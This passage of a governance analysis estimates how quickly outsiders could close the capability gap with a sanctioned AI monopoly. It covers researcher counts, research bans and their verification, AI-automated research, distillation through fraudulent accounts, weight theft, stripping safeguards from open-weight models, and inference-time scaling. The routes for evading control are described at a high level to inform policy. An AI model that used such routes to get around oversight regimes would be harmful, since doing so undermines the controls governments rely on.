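| Situation | Plausible g | Central g | Hundredfold gap closes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project has the capability, and outsiders can use its models or read its methods | 4–15 | 8 | 2.2 years (1.7–3.3) |
| The project has the capability but works in secret; outsiders include a large state | 2.5–6 | 4 | 3.3 years (2.6–5.0) |
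| Nobody has the capability; outsiders include a large state | 2–5 | 3 | 4.2 years (2.9–6.6) |
| The project is secret or nobody has the capability; outsiders have only hidden chips | 1.5–3 | 2 | 6.6 years (4.2–11.4) |

If the rival is a large state, secrecy lowers the central rate from 8 to 4 and adds about 13 months to the time the rival needs to close a hundredfold gap. Governments would have to weigh this delay against the benefits of letting people use the project's models.

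The first row already includes ordinary distillation from public models, so an estimator who uses it and then subtracts more time for the same copying would count it twice. The other rows assume that outsiders get nothing from the project, that they have enough capable researchers, and that AI systems do not take over much of the research.

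## The people who could make the advances

The rates estimated so far assume that outsiders have all the capable researchers they need. A sanctioned project could try to change that by hiring the best researchers, and its member governments could forbid everyone else to work on frontier methods. Either step would lengthen the holding time if progress depends on a small group of researchers.

### How many people there are

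The MIRI treaty that Barnett builds on, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), includes counts of different groups that range from fewer than 150 people to tens of millions.

| Group counted | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People fit to run a frontier training budget | fewer than 150 | one executive's opinion |
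| People critical to frontier development | hundreds | common belief in the field |
| Technical staff of leading AI companies | about 5,000 | author lists, adjusted upwards |
| People who attend leading AI conferences | about 70,000 | attendance estimates |
| Staff of the main AI hardware companies | about 1 million | company headcounts |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | millions to tens of millions | users of courses and developer sites |

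Scher and colleagues reached the figure of 5,000 by first counting the names on technical papers and announcements. OpenAI credits 470 contributors to GPT-5, Google 1,135 to Gemini 1.5, and Meta 559 to Llama 3. Contributors to three Chinese models bring the total to 2,708. Scher and colleagues then nearly double this to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which do not publish enough detail for their contributors to be counted.

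Aaron Scher, the treaty's lead author, treats tens of thousands as a reasonable overall estimate in a later paper (Scher (2026), *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). The companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* prefers hundreds or low thousands in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*

If the lower figures are right, a project could hire nearly everyone who could make the advances. At an assumed $1 million each, 5,000 people would cost $5 billion a year, which a group of rich governments could afford. Hiring everyone who attends the conferences would cost fourteen times as much and empty many university departments.

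But outsiders may not need many people. The DeepSeek-V3 paper has 199 authors, Alibaba's Qwen3 paper has 177, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 paper has 168. A secret project of 200 people would have to recruit 4% of the 5,000, and their colleagues might notice. If it drew from the 70,000 instead, it would need only 0.3% of them.

### Where they work and where they trained

Most studies of "top" researchers count authors at NeurIPS, one of the leading AI conferences. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, call researchers top-tier if they had a paper accepted at the conference, which accepts about one submission in five. In a sample of 675 such authors from 2019, 59% worked at American institutions and 11% at Chinese ones. By 2022, the American share had fallen to 42% and the Chinese share had risen to 28%. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker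 2.0* also reports on a "most elite" group, roughly the top 2%, and found that the US was still by far their leading destination.

An accepted paper is a rough measure of ability. NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge the same submissions, and Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A good paper also doesn't prove that its author can manage a large training run. The conference studies are therefore a better guide to where a new team could recruit than to how many people could lead one.

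Many of the researchers who could be recruited are now in China. Nine of the ten universities that produced the most researchers at the 2025 conference were Chinese, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. The Economist's *China's lead in the battle for AI talent* reports that China has more active AI researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined. Nearly half of China's researchers are still in education, compared with around 30% in the West, so many of them would finish their training before a five-year monopoly ended.

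The US has kept most of the Chinese researchers it already had. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 who were working there in 2019 and found that 87 had stayed, ten had moved to Chinese institutions, and three had gone elsewhere. One of those ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot in 2023. Within a few years, its Kimi models were among the best open-weight models in the world. A project that kept 87% of the researchers it wanted to keep could still lose the few who could build a rival.

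### Whether concentration would slow outsiders

The case for a strong brake rests partly on skills that researchers can't learn from papers. They learn which small-scale results will hold at full scale by running large experiments, which only a few companies can afford. *If Anyone Builds It* attributes leading researchers' very high pay to the rarity of their skills. The scarcity of these researchers also makes secret recruitment easier to notice.

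However, useful ideas often come from people outside the leading companies. *If Anyone Builds It* gives three examples of algorithmic progress, and two of them came from elsewhere. Academics led by a group at Stanford developed FlashAttention, which speeds up a central step in running a Transformer. DeepSeek developed GRPO, a method for training models after pre-training. Hiring the staff of the largest American companies would not have prevented either advance.

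DeepSeek is also the best-documented case of a strong team that formed outside those companies. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, studied the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. Their 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers seven papers and 356 researchers. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could establish, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions.

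The company's core is the 31 people who appear on all seven papers, and only ten of them have purely Chinese careers. Some of the other 21 may have incomplete records, but experience abroad seems to be more common in the core than among the authors as a whole. The 80 authors who have had an American affiliation are the most cited, and most of them now work in China.

Judged roughly by citations, DeepSeek's staff were not far behind OpenAI's even in 2025. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI compared them with the 265 people OpenAI credited on its o1 reasoning model. The median OpenAI author had 338 citations and the median DeepSeek author 249. OpenAI's average was 4,403, so a small number of highly cited researchers accounted for most of its lead.

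DeepSeek shows that a team with few famous names can catch up when it has leaders to follow, but not how fast such a team would advance on its own. For a monopoly that excludes China, this is still strong evidence against relying on recruitment. The DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi papers alone list 544 people, and the project could not expect to hire most of them. The central rates given earlier for a large state should therefore stay the same.

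If China were part of the project, the outsiders would be small states and illegal groups, and a shortage of qualified people could slow them a great deal. They would have to build a team from people the project had not hired and the law had not stopped from helping them.

### What a research ban would cover

The arithmetic supports Barnett's view that any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need limits on research. In six months, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 1.7 at g = 3 and 3.2 at g = 10. In two years, it falls by factors of 9 and 100.

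The MIRI treaty would restrict research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, including ways to train it across scattered sites that inspectors would miss. It would also restrict research into alternatives to machine learning, better AI chips and better ways to make them. An international body would decide which of this work could continue under monitoring and which had to stop. States could not fund, publish or teach banned research. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal unless it advanced AI's general abilities.

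That boundary would be hard to draw in advance. The inventors of the Transformer tested it mainly on translation, which would have looked harmless.

Under a monopoly, the project's own staff would be exempt, so researchers would have a legal way to continue their work. Under a general halt they would have none, and governments might have to pay them to do something else. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, which several governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

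Scher guesses that a ban would reduce total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people obey the law and investors would withdraw. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people expect governments to enforce the ban.

Even a rough version of this effect would change the estimate for outsiders who have only hidden chips. At the central rate of g = 2, they close a hundredfold gap in 6.6 years. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, they would need 66 years. Progress might slow less, since researchers often duplicate one another's work and those who remained could choose the most promising ideas. If the rate of progress instead fell with the square root of effort, they would need 21 years. No one has established which rule is more accurate, and both leave out the savings outsiders could make by applying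 published methods.

The guess also applies only where governments enforce the ban. A state outside the agreement would have no reason to reduce its effort, and Barnett warns that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate.

### Checking compliance

Scher lists 28 measures that would help governments verify a ban. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective against secret projects. Governments could offer informants asylum. They could also pay them, as the American financial regulator does, with 10–30% of the penalties it collects. Inspectors could also interview researchers and search suspected sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets members demand short-notice inspections anywhere in another member's territory, but none has ever done so.

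Companies that declared their work would face closer supervision. AI systems could read their code and experiment records and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors could also check large training runs for methods that were unknown before the ban. A group that secretly developed a better method on a small cluster would then risk exposure by using it on monitored chips. The check would not help if the group also had enough hidden chips for the final run.

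Small experiments are the hardest to detect. About half of the innovations in Barnett's earlier study needed at most eight H100s, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The treaty's drafters accept that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might work undetected on an entirely new approach.

These measures would also affect scientists who have nothing to do with frontier AI. People in neighbouring fields might have to register their plans, submit papers for approval before publication, and work on monitored computers. The treaty would allow inspectors to track where some of them lived and worked. Scher warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that badly written rules could do harm unintentionally. Protecting whistleblowers is among the least intrusive options, and MIRI's *Summary*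 (2026) notes that it needs no new technology.

### The nuclear precedent

Some supporters of research limits argue that governments have already done something similar with nuclear weapons. In their view, International Atomic Energy Agency inspections have discouraged research into cheaper weapons for decades without mass surveillance. Under an equivalent system for AI, most computer scientists could work undisturbed, but the authorities would contact anyone who tried to publish a way of halving training costs.

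American law provides a partial precedent. Since 1946, it has treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979, the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

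Critics reply that the restrictions on nuclear research are much looser than supporters suggest. Physicists have studied laser enrichment of uranium since the 1970s, and they can still publish basic research that might one day make it cheap. Enrichment may have stayed difficult mainly because of the physics rather than the rules. If a cheap method did appear, inspectors could still try to control the uranium. A better AI training method, by contrast, lets an outsider use fewer chips, which makes the physical evidence harder to find.

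AI research would also tempt more people to work independently than bomb design does. Supporters answer that such people would not get far without industrial funding, which would disappear if society came to regard the work as shameful. Their argument is stronger if only large experiments can show that the most valuable methods work. But the limits would then last only as long as the stigma did, and a government that wanted the capability badly enough could fund the work itself.

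### When models do the research

Controls on people achieve little once AI systems can do the research. Scher points out that a secret project would then need only chips, and that models are much easier to copy and harder to detect than people.

AI companies say their models already speed up research. Anthropic's central estimate, described earlier, was a 1.88-fold speedup. In July 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI's 81-page document on the model's capabilities and risks does not mention this contribution.

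They also ran an independent test of whether AI agents could do research on their own. They took the central questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, and gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and extra computing power for experiments. Those researchers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

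The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible hypotheses but tested them on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the design. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures.

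Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had done the work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But Kirgis and colleagues doubt that bias explains the verdicts, because the papers' faults were serious. The result may soon be out of date, as both companies have since released stronger models.

The study is also less reassuring about catch-up progress than about original research. Kirgis and colleagues cite other experiments in which agents beat human experts at tasks with a clear score, including speeding up the training of GPT-2-sized models. Outsiders trying to reach a known capability with less compute can also score their progress clearly, at least in small experiments. They could have agents try thousands of changes while a few good researchers choose the direction and judge which results would hold at scale.

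Even this partial automation would make a secret project easier to staff. If agents took over nine-tenths of the work of a 200-person team, the project would need to recruit only 20 people. Automation could also help outsiders who already have enough staff catch up sooner. If agents doubled the pace of a large state's research, the central estimate of the time it would need to close a hundredfold gap with a secretive project would fall from 3.3 years to 1.7.

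Scher's first safeguard is to prevent anyone from training models that can do AI research. Governments might, for example, limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require low scores on tests of research ability. But no current test can establish the limit of a model's abilities. A sanctioned project would probably want models that can do AI research for its own work anyway. It would then have to stop outsiders from obtaining them, and Scher thinks the security of today's AI companies is unlikely to keep out a well-resourced state.

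## Distillation, leaked methods and stolen models

The earlier rates for outsiders facing a secretive project apply only if nothing gets out of it. But outsiders might learn how the project trains its models, collect the models' answers, or obtain a copy of a model. A copy would save them by far the most time, because they would not have to train a model themselves.

If a leak divides the compute that outsiders need by L, the formula becomes

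T = ln(C/(L × A)) / ln(g)

and the wait is ln(L)/ln(g) years shorter. For a large state at the central rate of g = 4, a tenfold saving is worth about 20 months. For outsiders with only hidden chips, at g = 2, it is worth 3.3 years. Slow outsiders gain more from the same leak because they would have needed longer to find the saving themselves.

### Leaked methods

Outsiders who learn of a better training method can skip the search for it, but they still have to train a model. Reasoning models are a well-documented example. OpenAI previewed o1 on 12 September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason before answering, and that the model did better with more of this training and more time to think. It kept the details of the method secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks later, on 20 November,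 and on 20 January 2025 it released R1, which roughly matched o1 on mathematics and coding tests.

DeepSeek disclosed far more than OpenAI had. It let anyone download R1 and published a paper on how it trained the model. In one experiment, DeepSeek took a base model, which had only learned to predict text, and rewarded it mainly for correct answers, without giving it any worked examples of reasoning. The model's score on a hard mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The paper also describes two approaches that failed, so readers could avoid them.

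They still needed a base model, either their own or someone else's. DeepSeek already had one, V3, which had taken about 2.8 million chip-hours to train. DeepSeek later reported that turning V3 into R1 took about 147,000 more chip-hours, or 5% of the V3 figure.

OpenAI gave details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues conclude that new methods now spread when they leak, when employees change jobs, and when other researchers discover them independently. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered an OpenAI discussion forum in 2023 and taken details of its technology, though not from the systems where the company builds its models. In January 2026, an American jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres.

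The value of a complete leak depends on how far ahead the project's methods are. Suppose the project cuts the compute requirement sixfold a year and a large state cuts it fourfold. After two years, the project has cut it 36-fold and the state 16-fold, so a complete leak would cut the state's requirement by a further factor of 2.25, saving it about seven months of progress. After five years, a leak would save it nearly 18 months. For outsiders with hidden chips who halve the requirement each year, a leak after two years would save 3.2 years. These are upper limits, since documents leave out much of the practical skill.

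A single leaked idea may be worth much less. If outsiders would have found it within a year anyway, the leak saves them at most a year, however much compute the idea saves. DeepSeek showed a working reasoning model so soon after o1 that a stolen recipe could have saved it only a few months.

### How distillation saves compute

In distillation, developers ask a strong model, the *teacher*, many questions and train a weaker one, the *student*, to produce the same answers. The student learns from worked solutions to the right kinds of problem instead of web pages that people wrote for other purposes. Because each solution gives it something to imitate at every word, it also gets more guidance than it would from reinforcement learning, where it may try a problem many times before it produces anything worth rewarding.

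Developers who have the teacher's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can also see the probability the teacher assigned to every alternative for each word. The student then learns which other words would have been reasonable, as well as the one the teacher produced.

DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, is the classic example of distillation. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. But its developers had the teacher's weights, so they could train the student on the teacher's full probabilities and copy some of the teacher's layers into it. Someone who can only read a chatbot's answers can't use either method.

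DeepSeek and Alibaba have more recently compared distillation with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used R1 to prepare about 800,000 training examples and trained several smaller models on them. One, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on the mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. The same small model scored 47.0% when DeepSeek used reinforcement learning instead. Alibaba compared the two methods on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 chip-hours and produced a score of 67.6%, while distillation took 1,800 and produced 74.4%. Alibaba owned the teacher model, so it could use that model's full output probabilities.

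In both comparisons, the student started from a finished base model. Distillation made the last stage of training about ten times cheaper in Alibaba's case, but somebody had already paid for pre-training. If this last stage makes up a share s of all the compute that a capability needs, and distillation cuts it tenfold, then

L = 1 / (1 − 0.9s)

L is about 1.8 when the last stage is half of the total, and about 5.3 when it is nine-tenths. Distillation therefore saves outsiders more as developers put more of their compute into the later stages.

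Mathematics problems with short, checkable answers may also be unusually easy to learn through distillation. The blogger ziyunli, who has annotated Anthropic's claims about distillation, cites a 2023 warning by Gudibande and colleagues that student models can pick up a teacher's style without its ability. On tasks unlike those in the training examples, the gap between student and teacher barely closed. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, and reported that distillation preserves selected skills in smaller models but cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do.

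### Whether distillation explains rivals' progress

American companies have spent much of 2026 accusing Chinese rivals of distilling their models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The questions focused on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and those grades could serve as rewards for reinforcement learning.

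Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, gives its size as 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. At that rate, about 640,000 exchanges a day, Alibaba could have collected in about 30 hours as many examples as DeepSeek used for its small models. Each account averaged only 26 exchanges a day, which is hardly suspicious, but Anthropic says it recognises such campaigns by patterns across many accounts.

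Other companies have made similar complaints. One campaign sent more than 100,000 requests to Google's Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. OpenAI has accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). In September, three American security agencies said that Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, which greatly shortened their development times (ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*).

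China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral practice (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). American companies also use distillation, sometimes from Chinese models. Thinking Machines, an American developer, reportedly used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to help generate early training data for its own model.

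Anthropic claims that its rivals' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on what they took from American models. It has a commercial interest in that claim and also uses it to defend export controls on chips. SCSP takes the threat seriously but warns that nobody has independently verified the companies' counts, and that a narrowing gap does not show what caused it.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, thousands of times more than a few billion tokens of copied answers, so such answers cannot have supplied most of what the model knows. They could still matter greatly in the last stage of training, where developers use far fewer examples and choose them carefully.

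The timing doesn't clearly show whether distillation helped Chinese models catch up. On Epoch AI's capability index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025. Most of that happened before the period the security agencies describe, though earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed. The gap then grew to about 9 points by November 2025, while distillation was supposedly under way. As the reported campaigns became larger, it narrowed again, to 5 points in a later comparison between Anthropic's Fable 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

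Kimi K3 is the most disputed case. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accusa Moonshot AI* describes a study in which K3 predicted Claude's reasoning far better than other open models did. This is good evidence that K3 learned from Claude's text, but it doesn't show how much ability K3 gained. The requests OpenAI traced for its accusation against Moonshot began on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, while Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*. Most of that material would have come too late for K3, though Moonshot could use it for a later model.

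thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks distillation from Claude is clearly part of the story but nothing close to the whole. With 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 was the largest open model so far, and he attributes many of its gains to its size. This seems the most reasonable reading. Distillation probably helped these companies with coding and other skills they specifically targeted, but they still needed large base models and good engineers. For outsiders who can only read a teacher's answers, a factor of 2 to 5 is easier to defend than DistilBERT's 33.

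### Closing public access

A sanctioned project could prevent most distillation by not offering its models to the public. Between February and September, Anthropic disrupted further distillation attacks by seven Chinese laboratories on its generally available models (Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*). This suggests that restricting access works, although Anthropic can report only the campaigns it has noticed.

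Partial restrictions are less reliable. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but resellers provide access through large networks of accounts and replace any accounts that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If a project opened a model to the public and withdrew access a month later, outsiders might already have collected the outputs they needed.

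Answers collected before the regime would also remain available. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), foreign developers have bought records of other people's conversations with American models. Outsiders could keep training on these records for years, though they would learn only what the older models could do. If the project let hospitals or ministries use its newer models, records of that use would need protection as well.

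### Stolen models

Outsiders with a finished copy of the model would have the capability as soon as they set up enough chips to run it, which could take only days. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around 1 terabyte, small enough for a portable drive. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold the weights, and two ordinary eight-chip servers would leave some memory for running the model. At 16 chips per copy, outsiders with 66,000 hidden chips could run about 4,000 copies at once.

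The best-known leaks of model weights came from recipients rather than break-ins at the developer. In March 2023, someone posted Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a version of an older Mistral model. A sanctioned project could avoid similar leaks by keeping all copies on its own computers.

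A state might still steal a model's weights, and a successful theft might never become public. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, defines five levels of security, the highest of which would withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. It warns that protecting weights from such attackers would require much more investment over several years. A government-backed project could afford this, but its models would also be a more tempting target than any company's are today.

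Recovering a stolen model would be close to impossible. Barnett thinks authorities might stop it from spreading further if only a small group had it, but they could hardly confirm that nobody had made another copy. Someone may also have taken a copy out of the building before inspectors arrived. Barnett points out that developers might try to keep a copy too, which would be much easier for them than for an outsider.

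Theft is better modelled as a yearly probability than as a factor in the estimate. If the chance of theft is 10% each year, the project has a 59% chance of going five years without one. At 20% a year, that falls to 33%. Nobody has the data to choose between these figures, but the calculation shows why a project with excellent control over chips could still lose its monopoly early.

### Models released before the regime

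A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. Outsiders would start with every open-weight model released before the regime began, and could remove those models' safeguards. If one of these models already has the dangerous capability, the holding time is zero. Ruberry reports that Anthropic has warned that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, rivals Claude Mythos in hacking ability. A regime meant to keep that level of hacking ability from outsiders would already be too late if it began now.

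Open models usually trail the best closed ones, so some capabilities would still be missing. But outsiders could start from an open model and do only the remaining training. According to DeepSeek's figures, training V3 and then R1 took about 2.9 million chip-hours, while someone who had downloaded V3's base model would have needed only the last 147,000. That makes L about 20, which is worth 2.2 years at g = 4 and 4.3 years at g = 2.

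The saving is much smaller when the target is far beyond the open model. If the model's training used a tenth of the compute that the dangerous capability requires, reusing the model saves at most about a tenth of that compute. The model's design or size may also limit what further training can achieve. Even then, outsiders could use it to generate training data, or train another model on its full output probabilities.

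The estimator should therefore remove the safeguards from the strongest open-weight models and test them before the regime begins. If none has the capability, the next step is to estimate how much more training the best one would need. That amount can replace C, with no separate factor for the open model.

### Adding leaks without counting them twice

The table shows what different leaks would be worth to a large state (g = 4) and to outsiders with only hidden chips (g = 2). The savings are examples based on the figures above.

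| What outsiders obtain | L, the factor that divides C | Time saved at g = 4 | Time saved at g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the project's methods after two years | 2.25 at g = 4; 9 at g = 2 | 0.6 years | 3.2 years |
| A teacher's answers, if the last stage is half of training | 1.8 | 0.4 years | 0.9 years |
| A teacher's answers, if the last stage is nine-tenths of training | 5.3 | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
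| A base model that needs only the last 5% of training | 20 | 2.2 years | 4.3 years |
| The finished model | no training needed | the whole remaining wait | the whole remaining wait |

A leak can shorten the wait by at most the time remaining. Some of the factors also overlap. A leaked method for teaching models to reason and a large collection of a teacher's reasoning would both make the last stage of training cheaper, so multiplying their factors would overstate the saving. A base model and a teacher's answers overlap less, because the base model replaces pre-training while the answers make the last stage cheaper.

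These factors should be used with the lower rates for a secretive project, because the central rate of 8 for an open project already includes the effects of published methods and ordinary distillation. The measured catch-up rate of 10 also includes them, at least partly. The size of their contribution is unclear, because Epoch AI notes that some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very fast progress.

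The estimate of C can contain the same mistake. If it is based on a model distilled from a stronger one, it is already lower than it would have been without distillation. Outsiders without a stronger model to learn from would need more compute than C, so the estimated holding time would be too short. Dividing C again for distillation would count the saving twice and shorten the estimate further.

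## More capability without new training

Outsiders who have trained, downloaded or stolen a strong model can often make it more capable by using more *inference-time compute*, the compute used each time a trained model runs. With enough of it, a model trained with less than C may still reach the dangerous capability.

A cap on training does not prevent existing models from becoming more capable, and the treaty that Barnett builds on permits such gains, on the assumption that no existing model is catastrophically dangerous. If a model became dangerous when people ran it for long enough, inspectors would have to monitor how people use chips as well as what they train, even in very small clusters. But Barnett notes that if the dangerous use takes a great many chips, outsiders may be able to do this only in large data centres that inspectors already watch.

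### How outsiders could spend the compute

The simplest way to get more capability from a trained model is to let it reason for longer. With more tokens, it can break a problem into parts, find its mistakes and try another approach.

Outsiders can also run the model many times on the same problem and keep the best answer. This works well when a program can check the answers. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and the checker finds it. Without a checker, someone has to choose among a thousand answers, perhaps by taking the most common one or asking another model to judge.

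A *scaffold* is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to work through long tasks. It might let the model run code, or summarise its earlier work when the record becomes too long to read at once. It can also divide a project among several copies of the model, called agents, so that one plans and others do the work or look for errors.

### Trading training compute for inference compute

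In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) estimated how much extra inference compute a model would need to match one trained with more compute. They studied a board game, computer programming and several kinds of language task. Their estimated ranges, relative to models like GPT-4, depend heavily on the task.

| Kind of task | Extra inference compute | Training compute saved |
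|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that need no specific facts or narrow skills | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Tasks that need step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checks and cheap failures | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

They had seen the last kind of saving only in programming problems and formal mathematical proofs. They also expected combining techniques to save at most a factor of about 100 to 1,000, because two techniques often fix the same weakness.

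A company that serves millions of users has a strong reason to keep each answer cheap. A group that wants to solve one problem can spend more on each answer and get much more out of the same model than the company's customers usually do. But GPT-4 answered without long reasoning, and today's reasoning models have already used up some of the savings in the table.

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord summarises the evidence in a simpler rule: ten times the inference compute often helps as much as 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute. If m is the multiple of inference compute and E the multiple of training compute it replaces, then

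E = mᵃ, with a between about 0.5 and 1

A hundredfold increase in inference compute would substitute for a 10- to 100-fold increase in training compute. This tradeoff holds only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude, according to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*.

In a more recent check, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, for *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a MIRI fellowship project. To score 70%, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while models trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million. He describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but the ratio of his two figures is about 14. Either ratio puts a within Ord's range. The increase in inference compute may be smaller than either ratio, because models trained with less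 compute are usually smaller and use less compute per token. He averaged the ten best results in each group instead of comparing matched models, so differences in training methods could also affect the result.

### The compute-equivalent gain

Extra tokens, tools, scaffolds and light retraining can all improve a finished model. To compare them, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines the *compute-equivalent gain*. If a model trained with X FLOP does as well with an improvement as a model trained with X′ FLOP does without it, the gain is X′/X.

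Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, was trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on several tests, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. Tool use therefore helped as much as multiplying training compute by more than 20, and the extra training used about 0.1% as much compute as the original run. Asking a model to reason step by step helped as much as multiplying training compute by more than 9, but took ten times the inference compute. On a mathematics test, having a second model pick the best of 100 solutions was equivalent to multiplying training compute by more than 26, and took 200 times the inference compute.

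Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed raised performance by as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold, and any fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. But the gains were often specific to one kind of task. Training a model to follow human instructions improved its results on instruction-following tests by as much as using more than 3,900 times the compute, but didn't improve its results on many other language tests. Multiplying such figures together therefore doesn't give a general gain in capability.

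They also took their results from other people's papers and have little confidence in any single estimate. Developers have since built many of these techniques into their products, so outsiders who start with a modern model already have most of the benefit. An estimator can therefore count only what a better scaffold or a larger budget would add.

### Measurements on recent models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has measured how much recent models gain from larger token budgets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far more tokens than usual. The models could summarise earlier work to free up space, and they could submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs, the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct.

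| Test | Usual limit, in tokens | Raised limit | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

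The two software tests already had generous limits, which may explain their small gains. HealthBench did not, yet using more than 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference to the score. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 problems.

Earlier tests used 71 hacking exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. All ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of AISI's tasks in that study required a budget of between 10 million and 50 million tokens. Models released before November 2025 gained less from the extra tokens than newer ones did.

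Having to double the tokens for each gain may not be much of a limit, because the starting price is very low. At 50 million tokens, an average run cost AISI about $10. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. If the trend continued, another 25 points would take 25 times as many tokens, or roughly $250 per attempt. A state could easily afford that, and so could many criminal groups. Nobody has established that the trend continues that far, and AISI warns that it may not apply outside cybersecurity.

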